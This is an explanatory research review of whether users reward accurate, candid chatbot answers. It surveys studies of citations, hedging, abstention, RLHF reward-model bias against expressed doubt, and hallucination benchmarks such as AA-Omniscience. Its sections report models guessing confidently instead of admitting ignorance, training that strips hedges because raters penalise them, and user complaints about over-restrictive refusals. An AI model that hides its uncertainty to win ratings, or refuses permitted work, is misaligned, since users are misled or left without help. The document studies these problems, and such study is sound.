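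But a list can also hide a demand. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. The researchers collected 16 common concerns about AI from the internet and asked people to rate each one. Misinformation, including deepfakes, came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Wrong answers from chatbots weren't on the list, so the survey can't show whether Americans worry more about deepfakes than about hallucinations. The researchers later named four concerns that had become more prominent while the survey was running, such as the environmental effects of data centres, but chatbot errors weren't among those either.

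The same survey shows another weakness of rating lists. People who were very concerned about one item tended to be concerned about all of them, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A person's rating of misinformation therefore partly reflects how worried they are about AI in general.

The open answers in STELA, PRISM and the Claude interviews are the best evidence against these objections. None of the three relied on a list alone, and accuracy came up in all of them. The agreement is impressive because the people and the questions were so different: members of marginalised groups discussed offensive speech, paid survey participants wrote instructions for an AI, and Claude users talked about their hopes.

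Organisers still influence open answers, however. In the written feedback that PRISM's participants gave after their conversations, "factual" appears 310 times and "informative" 433 times. But the earlier questionnaire had asked them how important it was for an AI to give "factual and informative responses", so they may have borrowed the words. Somebody also has to summarise the answers. Two researchers did this in STELA, and Claude did it in the interviews, using categories that no participant had seen.

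### What would people give up for it?

More checking can make an answer slower or more expensive, more caveats make it longer, and an AI system that declines to answer more often is less useful. Very few exercises asked people to accept these drawbacks. Even the pairwise survey with OpenAI only made people choose between different ways of making AI safe, not between convenience and accuracy.

Participants in STELA wanted the chatbot to be polite and considerate, but several insisted that this should never come at the expense of the truth. This is stronger than approving of accuracy alone, because they ranked it above something else they wanted. It is still only the opinion of several people in a small study, and politeness is fairly easy to give up when discussing a hypothetical user. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't settle which rules should take priority when rules conflict.

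Several of PRISM's participants asked for "short", "concise" or even "blunt" responses, while others wanted an AI that admits when it doesn't know. A chatbot can say "I don't know" in three words, but sources and reasons for doubt take more space. The experiment couldn't measure how people would balance these wishes, because the researchers told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words.

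PRISM participants did have to choose between responses. For each opening message, they rated up to four answers from different models, continued the conversation with their favourite and then rated the reasons for their choice. The importance they had earlier given to a quality such as factuality was only weakly related to these later ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. For example, people may find it hard to describe their preferences in general, or a quality they care about may not have been relevant to the conversation, as when someone who values factuality asks for a poem.

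The researchers also looked for features that raised or lowered an answer's score. Refusals to engage lowered it significantly. So did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. Longer answers tended to score higher, despite the requests for brevity. Together with formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

This doesn't show that participants dislike admitted uncertainty. Many of the conversations were about values or controversies, as the researchers had requested, and refusing to discuss abortion differs from admitting that you don't know a date. The experiment also didn't test whether participants could tell true answers from false ones, so those who gave factuality as a reason for their choice may have meant only that the answer sounded factual.

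The Claude interviews also suggest that caution can frustrate users. Excessive restrictions worried 11.7% of users, or roughly 9,400 people, though more than twice as many worried about unreliability. Those worried about restrictions complained mostly about safety filters and paternalism. Some of them might welcome an honest "I don't know", but others might see it as another refusal to help.

We have even less evidence about speed and convenience. In the small interview studies behind CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), people who used chatbots for news knew the answers were imperfect but found the chatbots too convenient to give up. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that earlier mistakes hadn't put interviewees off.

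## Do people reward the accuracy and candour they ask for?

An imperfect answer can still be worth having, so people who keep using a chatbot they know to be unreliable aren't necessarily inconsistent. A better test of whether people reward accuracy and candour is to show them different answers and see which ones they prefer, trust or act on. In these experiments, people reward better information when they can recognise it, but they also reward irrelevant citations and long explanations, and strongly dislike getting no answer.

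The experiments measure different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Satisfaction is a third measure. A user who trusts an answer less after the model says "I'm not sure" is responding to what the model said rather than penalising its candour. Lower satisfaction, or a vote for a rival model that sounds surer, is better evidence that users penalise candour.

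### Votes for answers with citations

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people putting their own questions to chatbots with web search. A total of 11,650 users in 136 countries took part between 18 March and 8 May 2025. They saw answers from two anonymous models side by side and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how differences between the answers related to the votes.

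Answers with more citations tended to win. A lead of one unit on the researchers' normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (coefficient 0.209). Length mattered more. The same lead in length would raise the chance from 50% to about 58% (coefficient 0.334).

Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations to test whether votes depended on what the citations pointed to. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

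These are only correlations. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough, and people may have voted for the thoroughness. But if users had been checking the links, we would expect the two figures, 0.29 and 0.27, to be much further apart.

The users' preferences also differed from the collective dialogue's rules on wars, which ranked news agencies above social media and forums. In Search Arena, answers that cited social media, community platforms such as Substack or technical sites such as Stack Overflow did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone fixing a program has good reason to prefer Stack Overflow to a news agency. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia did worse because its articles are often too broad for the question or not current enough.

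In a more encouraging part of the study, the researchers entered the same Gemini model in a general chatbot contest with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Neither version had a significant lead over 544 comparisons, but people preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012). Since they couldn't see the links, they were probably responding to the precise figures, dates and names the model had found online, although precision can also make a false answer look good.

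### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how irrelevant citations affect people's trust in answers. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, an answer came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

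Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When people looked at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). So irrelevant citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't look at them.

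Random citations did noticeably worse than relevant ones overall, which is odd because participants checked only one answer in ten and so had little chance to notice the problem. Chance differences between the groups may partly explain this. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all of these effects look more certain than they are.

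*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. It was the same for everyone, and only the presentation varied. Participants rated each answer on a 7-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

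References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. For seven of the questions, some participants saw a version with one broken or irrelevant reference. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One bad link is easy to miss, so this is a fairly weak test of whether bad references reduce trust. The gain from references is also small, given that nearly everyone in the vaccine dialogue wanted them.

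### How often people open the links

People check sources even less outside experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes browsing data shared by 900 American adults, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

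The comparison between 8% and 15% probably exaggerates how much the summaries reduce clicks. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 Google searches in seven countries, 49% of questions brought up an AI answer, but only 4% of searches for a particular website did. Someone looking for a website wants to click on it, so searches without a summary would lead to more clicks anyway. Google also objects that Pew's method is unrepresentative, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*.

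The 1% figure is more relevant here. It means that links give most users little protection when they read a false answer, because hardly anyone will find out if a page doesn't support the claim attached to it. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to sources, since many searches are about trivial things and a link can be worth having even if one rarely opens it.

### Guessing a model's confidence from its prose

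Most people judge an answer by reading it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. In the main experiments, 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Users normally don't see this figure.

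The table shows how often people who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability, but little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people might judge accuracy better on everyday questions, which are easier. The models tested are also old now.

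In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses had about 9 and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. This greater trust in longer explanations may also have helped the longer answers in Search Arena, although users there who wanted a fact cared less than half as much about length.

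### When the model says "I'm not sure"

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording of the model's answers. People gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy when it wrote that it was not sure, and higher ones when it wrote that it was. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to its real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

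It didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Users learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not which answer is right, so hedges are most useful to people who know something about the subject or can look it up.

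*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person, participants relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right. The hedges also lowered their confidence in the system, so hedging would have looked like a failure if judged only by trust.

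In Li and Aral's experiment on uncertainty, some participants saw highlighted answers. Green meant that Google had found similar content online, and orange meant that it had found differing content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Li and Aral conclude that revealing a model's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But no group saw only green, so the experiment can't show how signs of high confidence alone affect trust. Answers with only orange marks were trusted 0.34 points less than answers with both colours, which means most of the loss came from the warnings. The researchers had marked claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence, so it was reasonable for people to trust those answers less.

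People spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one, so the warnings didn't prompt closer reading. References added about six seconds per answer.

### When the model gives no answer

People react much more strongly to abstention than to hedging. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared true answers, false answers and abstentions. In February 2026, 599 Americans each put 18 prepared questions to a simulated chatbot, on subjects such as health, law and physics. The chatbot answered every question for one group, and half of its answers were false. It abstained two or four times for the other groups, with or without giving a reason.

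People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Working from the published differences, the average ratings were about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for abstentions. People were far more satisfied with a false answer than with "I'm unable to answer that question", even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

Explaining why the chatbot had abstained helped when abstentions were rare. When it abstained twice, explaining that it had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with those responses from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, the same explanations made no significant difference.

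Participants also rated the answers of the chatbot that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of the chatbot that always answered. We might expect people to trust a system more if it sometimes admits ignorance, since it presumably answers only when it has grounds to. In this experiment, though, participants were right not to, because the researchers had assigned the abstentions by rotation and half of the remaining answers were still false.

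Yet all five groups had about the same overall opinion of the chatbot's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Only participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the abstaining versions lower, by about 0.4 points on a 5-point scale. These participants were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A company that looked only at ratings of single responses would conclude that users strongly dislike abstention, while one that asked about the product as a whole might see no problem.

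The experiment may make abstention look worse than it is. The participants had no use for the answers and lost nothing by believing a false one. They also had to say how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer" even when the AI hadn't given one. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine might view abstention more favourably.

### From raters' tastes to a model's habits

Ratings of single responses matter because companies use them in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot on many more prompts to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

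Suppose a chatbot is unsure about a date and produces two responses, one that simply states it and one that adds "I'm not certain". If the date is wrong and the rater doesn't check it, the plain response will usually seem better, even to a rater who has no preference for falsehoods. The reward model learns to score expressions of doubt lower, even on prompts that no person has rated. The chatbot then drops its hedges, including those that would have warned users of a mistake.

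Reward models show evidence of such a bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, describes a test in which reward models scored plain statements above those with added confidence, such as "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. The raters behind these scores apparently disliked doubt more than they liked added confidence. Training on their choices would make a chatbot sound as many already do, rarely boasting but also rarely admitting that it might be wrong.

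Comparisons of models before and after this training give similar results. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), the confidence that models stated on test questions was spread over the scale before RLHF and mostly near the top afterwards. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites 2023 work in which RLHF made models' internal probabilities less reliable but improved the calibration of their stated numerical confidence.

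Raters are only one possible cause. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model may produce an assertive explanation because, once it has written an answer, it continues with text that fits that answer. Tests that give points for lucky guesses also push models towards answering.

### What people want, or what they can see?

Economists often treat people's choices as better evidence of what they want than their statements. On this view, people want a quick, complete answer and say they want sources and candour because it sounds responsible. Another explanation is that people do want accuracy but can reward only what they can judge quickly. They notice when an answer is hedged or missing, but they can't tell at a glance whether a confident answer is true.

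The low rate of clicks on links and the low satisfaction with abstentions both fit the economists' reading. Opening a link is easy, yet people rarely do it. Nahar and colleagues argue that participants can't simply have mistaken the false answers for true ones, because they rated the false answers as less accurate. But the difference was only about 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, and the overall average implies that false answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy. Participants seem to have thought that these answers might well be right, and preferring a possibly correct answer to no answer is quite different from preferring one they know is false.

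Most of the other results are easier to explain by what people can see. Irrelevant citations do almost as well as good ones in votes, but in the experiment by Ding and colleagues their advantage disappeared among people who looked at the citations. Longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgement. People also prefer a model with web search for factual questions when its links are hidden, and they use honest hedges to avoid mistakes, which would be strange if they didn't care about accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made participants less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. It notes that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't have this benefit.

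A direct test would be to tell people which answers were false and let them choose again. Neither Miroyan and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues did this. It seems very likely that most people would switch, at least on questions that matter to them. If so, quick votes are a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot, and a company that trains on them will give people less accuracy than they would choose if they knew which answers were false.

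Users would probably still dislike abstention, however, because even a well-informed user would often rather have a doubtful answer than none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes a compromise for factual answers, in which the model answers but flags the particular date or line of code that is uncertain, giving users a specific reason to check it. Li and Aral's highlighting worked similarly, and people trusted the answers much more when the warnings appeared alongside marks on claims that had held up.

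## How often do current models state falsehoods instead of admitting they do not know?

Leading models differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods instead of admitting they do not know. On a hard test of factual knowledge in autumn 2026, the most knowledgeable models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. On the remaining questions, some gave a wrong answer more than half the time, while others hardly ever did. False statements seem to be much rarer in ordinary conversations, where most questions are easier.

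### How the test works

The test is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say they wanted questions from fields where people use AI for work, instead of trivia, so they chose 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program that used OpenAI's GPT-5 took facts from authoritative publications and turned them into 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, such as names, dates and numbers.

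The program then revised or deleted questions that were ambiguous or depended too much on a particular text. One draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the final question specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The program deleted a question about the date of the last change to the documentation for the programming language Python, because the answer was a detail of the source and not a fact about the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard. They wanted only an expert in the field to know the answers.

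The model has to answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Its instructions tell it to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then compares the response with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton:

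| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a reliable source | Not attempted |

The grader is lenient towards hedged guesses. One of its sample questions asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. If the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. But the grader is strict about some details. If the answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, it marks "1.5" as incorrect. A few of the falsehoods the test counts are therefore answers that many people would accept.

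Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate from these grades:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. Artificial Analysis treats this rate as a measure of guessing, but it is only an approximate one. A model may have learned a false fact in training, in which case its wrong answer isn't a guess, and a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

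The test also produces a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, and so does a model that never answers. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

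Artificial Analysis has since replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the grader, and it warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Scores from autumn 2026

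The table shows results from version 1.1. The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the others come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a continually updated results page. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from an October article by Artificial Analysis on Gemini 4 Carbon. "Max" and "high" describe how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A tilde marks figures calculated from the published scores, rates and rankings.

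| Model and setting | Date (2026) | Hallucination rate | Right answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | By 1 November | ~69% | 68% | ~22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November | 59% | ~66% or more | ~20% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Late October | 50% | ~65% | ~17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Late October | 11% | ~59% | ~5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Late October | 4% | ~49% or less | ~2–4% |

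Two of the accuracy figures are bounds inferred from rankings. Artificial Analysis reports that only Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra should be at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 66% at its best setting. Gemini 4 Argon answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It gave so few wrong answers that a higher accuracy would have earned it one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 46, and it did not place in the top three.

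The Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table answer more questions correctly, but Google's models guess much less often. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about six percentage points fewer right answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and only about a quarter as many wrong ones. It therefore had the highest net score at the start of November, 54, compared with 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, had a hallucination rate of 55% at maximum effort, similar to Astra's.

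The table compares some models at maximum effort with others at high effort, but this probably doesn't explain much of the difference. On the original test in September, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose by one point with a similar increase in effort.

A model that knows very little can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis found in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is more impressive because the model also answered most of the questions correctly.

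### Two invented models

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions and no answer is partially correct. Model A gets 600 right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 400. Model B gets 500 right and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 500. The accuracies are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 164 | 480 |
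| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 24% | 2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 28% | 4% |
| Net score | 36 | 48 |

About 28% of model A's answers are false, though its hallucination rate of 59% could suggest that most are. The rate excludes the 600 questions that model A got right, so it can be high even for a very reliable model. A third model that got 950 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other 50 would have a rate of 100%, despite stating only 50 falsehoods.

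The rate can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. If we ignore partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were false, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's, so an answer from Haiku was no more likely to be true. Haiku did state falsehoods on far fewer questions, about 22% compared with 49% for GPT-5.

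Model A is the better choice for people who want as many right answers as possible, and model B for those who ask AI not to make things up, or to say when it doesn't know. Under the public constitution, model B does better on the rule about confidence and model A on the rule about helpfulness.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model A gives 100 more right answers than model B but 216 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 46% as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and will check them anyway, but hardly for someone who needs the dose of a medicine. For the real models Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the threshold is a little over 50%.

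The net score assumes that the harm and the good are equal. Jackson and colleagues recognise that this penalty is harsh and suggest that a later version could halve it. Model B would still score higher, but by 49 to 48.

User ratings might produce the opposite result. If people rated true answers, false answers and abstentions as they did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, model A would average 3.2 out of 5 for satisfaction and model B 2.6. In this rough illustration, a company that relied on such ratings would choose model A, despite its nearly twelve times as many falsehoods.

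### Errors in ordinary use

AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday conversations. OpenAI has tested this with thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access to look for errors. The website Aigazine reports the results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document in which the company describes the model's safety tests.

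| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These models are about a year old, so newer ones may well do better. The difference between the two columns still matters, because a response usually contains several claims and any of them can be wrong. If 0.8% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a response with 10 claims has about an 8% chance of containing a falsehood. With 50 claims, the chance is about 33%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because errors tend to cluster in certain responses. Even so, a low error rate per claim is less reassuring for someone who asks for a long report than for someone who asks for a date.

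A long answer can also mislead by omitting important facts, which tests of false statements don't detect. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-and-answer test about software because it was more likely to omit key facts. A model could also lower its rate of false claims by making fewer claims.

OpenAI has published more recent figures, but they changed repeatedly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra from its launch day in September. The announcement gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% early in the afternoon and 2% about three hours later. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models performed, and it kept changing the figure afterwards.

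GPT-6 Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's in the first version and nearly four-fifths lower in the second. That makes the improvement fairly credible, but not the exact rate.

Measured error rates also depend on which prompts are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination results on cases that users had flagged, and OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.6. Flagged cases are probably harder than average, so they should produce more errors than ordinary traffic. But people can only flag errors they notice. An invented reference that looks right may never enter the test, especially since users rarely open links. Good results on flagged cases show that a model has improved where people had caught earlier mistakes.

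### Medicine, law and web search

A general hallucination rate is also a poor guide to how a model will do in a particular profession. In the first AA-Omniscience results, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest net score on health, Claude 4.1 Opus on law and GPT-5.1 on business, so a hospital and a law firm would have had good reason to choose different models.

Some professional tests penalize falsehoods more severely than AA-Omniscience does. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from the company Harvey, in which AI agents complete 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. According to Artificial Analysis, graders check each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task. A single material hallucination means the work gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. In a test on long medical records, an answer must be complete and not contradict the patient's record.

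This is closer to how lawyers and doctors would judge the work. One invented case in a brief can damage a client, however good the rest is. But these tests give the model the documents it needs, so they measure whether its answers match those documents. AA-Omniscience measures recall of facts from training, so a model could do well on these tests and badly on that one, or the reverse.

A model that often guesses from memory might give few false answers if it searched the web whenever it was unsure. To do that, it has to detect when it lacks the answer, the ability AA-Omniscience tests. Jackson and colleagues argue that models without this ability search when they don't need to and fail to search when they should. A model also needs some background knowledge to search well, for example to interpret an acronym in the question.

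They therefore suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little factual knowledge but often decline to answer, may be well suited to systems with search. When Haiku can't answer a question, it is more likely to leave it to the search tool, though it can still misreport the page it finds.

### Why the rates differ so much

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra, and two months later Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model is very unlikely to have been thirty times worse. The two companies ran different tests, and "hallucination rate" doesn't always mean the same thing.

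OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44% and a hallucination rate of 52% on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions used earlier to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. These figures add up to 96%, so the hallucination rate seems to be the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Under Artificial Analysis' formula, the same results would give a rate of about 93%. The formula would also raise gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate from 26% to 33% and o4-mini's from 75% to 99%.

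The difficulty of the questions can matter even more. Suppose that when a model fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise admits it doesn't know. If it gets 66% of the questions on a hard test right, it states a falsehood on 20% of them. If it gets 98% of ordinary questions right, it states a falsehood on only 1.2%. A company could truthfully advertise an error rate of about 1% for this model even though a critic could correctly cite a hallucination rate of 59%.

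This calculation assumes that the model guesses equally often on hard and easy questions, which may not be true. A model might get an easy question wrong because it misread the question or had learned a common misconception, and then it would have little reason to abstain. It might also abstain more often when a question is obviously obscure.

Tests also differ in their instructions to the model. AA-Omniscience explicitly invites it to admit ignorance, which few people do when they ask a question. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is quite high for a model that was allowed to abstain. It might guess even more often without that invitation, though its training or a chatbot's standing instructions could compensate.

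Finally, the people who write and grade a test influence the results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote all the original questions, which could have affected the scores of related models. The questions are also all in English, and many sources come from English-speaking countries. These are good reasons not to make much of the difference between 55% and 59%, but they can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 59% on the same questions. Google's and OpenAI's models therefore behave differently when they don't know the answer.

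### More knowledge or more abstention?

Scores on the original AA-Omniscience rose quickly. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The highest accuracy was 39% in November 2025. Artificial Analysis reported 57% the following April, and by September it was 67%. Over the same period, from November to September, the highest net score rose from 4.8 to 44.

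Much of this improvement came from models answering more questions correctly. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort was one of the two most accurate models, and it gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions. In September 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, gave wrong answers to about 24%. But its hallucination rate, calculated from its accuracy and net score, was still about 73%, not far below GPT-5's 81%. It stated half as many falsehoods mainly because it could answer more of the questions.

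The larger Claude Opus models followed a similar pattern. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the original questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the newer questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 50%. The change of test makes this comparison less precise, although removing questions a model already gets right does not affect its hallucination rate.

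Making models larger doesn't seem to stop them from guessing either. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models that anyone can download, the larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. Their accuracy differed much less, at 56% on the old test and about 59% on the new one. Even allowing for the different questions, this is strong evidence that a company can greatly reduce guessing without making its model less knowledgeable.

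AA-Omniscience is too new to show the trend since 2024. OpenAI's figures cover an even shorter period, but they show that a newer model isn't always more truthful. In the test based on ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better than both. On SimpleQA, the October 2025 update of GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 52% of the questions, up from 49% for the version released in August.

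## Do the sources that AI systems cite support what they say?

Most links in AI answers lead to a real page on the right subject, but often the page doesn't contain the claim it is cited for. In a 2026 test of long research reports by eleven leading models, the cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the claims attached to them. AI systems also still invent references, which have turned up in more than 2,000 court decisions and thousands of scientific papers.

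### Four checks

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user wants to do. A fourth question is whether every claim that needs a source has one.

Different errors in legal citations need different checks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, distinguishes between a case that doesn't exist, a real case that doesn't support the point, and a real case that a court has since overturned. A free lookup tool catches the first error, but catching the second takes a careful reading of the case, and catching the third takes a database that tracks later decisions.

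Whether a source is good enough depends on the claim. A company's website is a fine source for its address but a poor one for praise of its products. EBU testers found that Gemini called Nvidia's graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers" in an answer where half the sources came from Nvidia.

### Precision and recall

Researchers use two measures for the checks on support and missing citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have a citation supporting them. Suppose someone asks about an old tramway and gets this (invented) answer:

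| Sentence | Cited page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Here is a short history of the harbour tramway. | None | Needs no source |
| 2. It opened in 1904. | A council page that gives 1904 | Supported |
| 3. It closed in 1951 after a fire. | A newspaper article on the fire and the closure | Supported |
| 4. At its peak it carried two million passengers a year. | A museum page with no passenger numbers | Not supported |
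| 5. It was the first electric tramway in the county. | None | Needs a source |

Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 67%. Of the four sentences that need a source, two have one that supports them, so recall is 50%.

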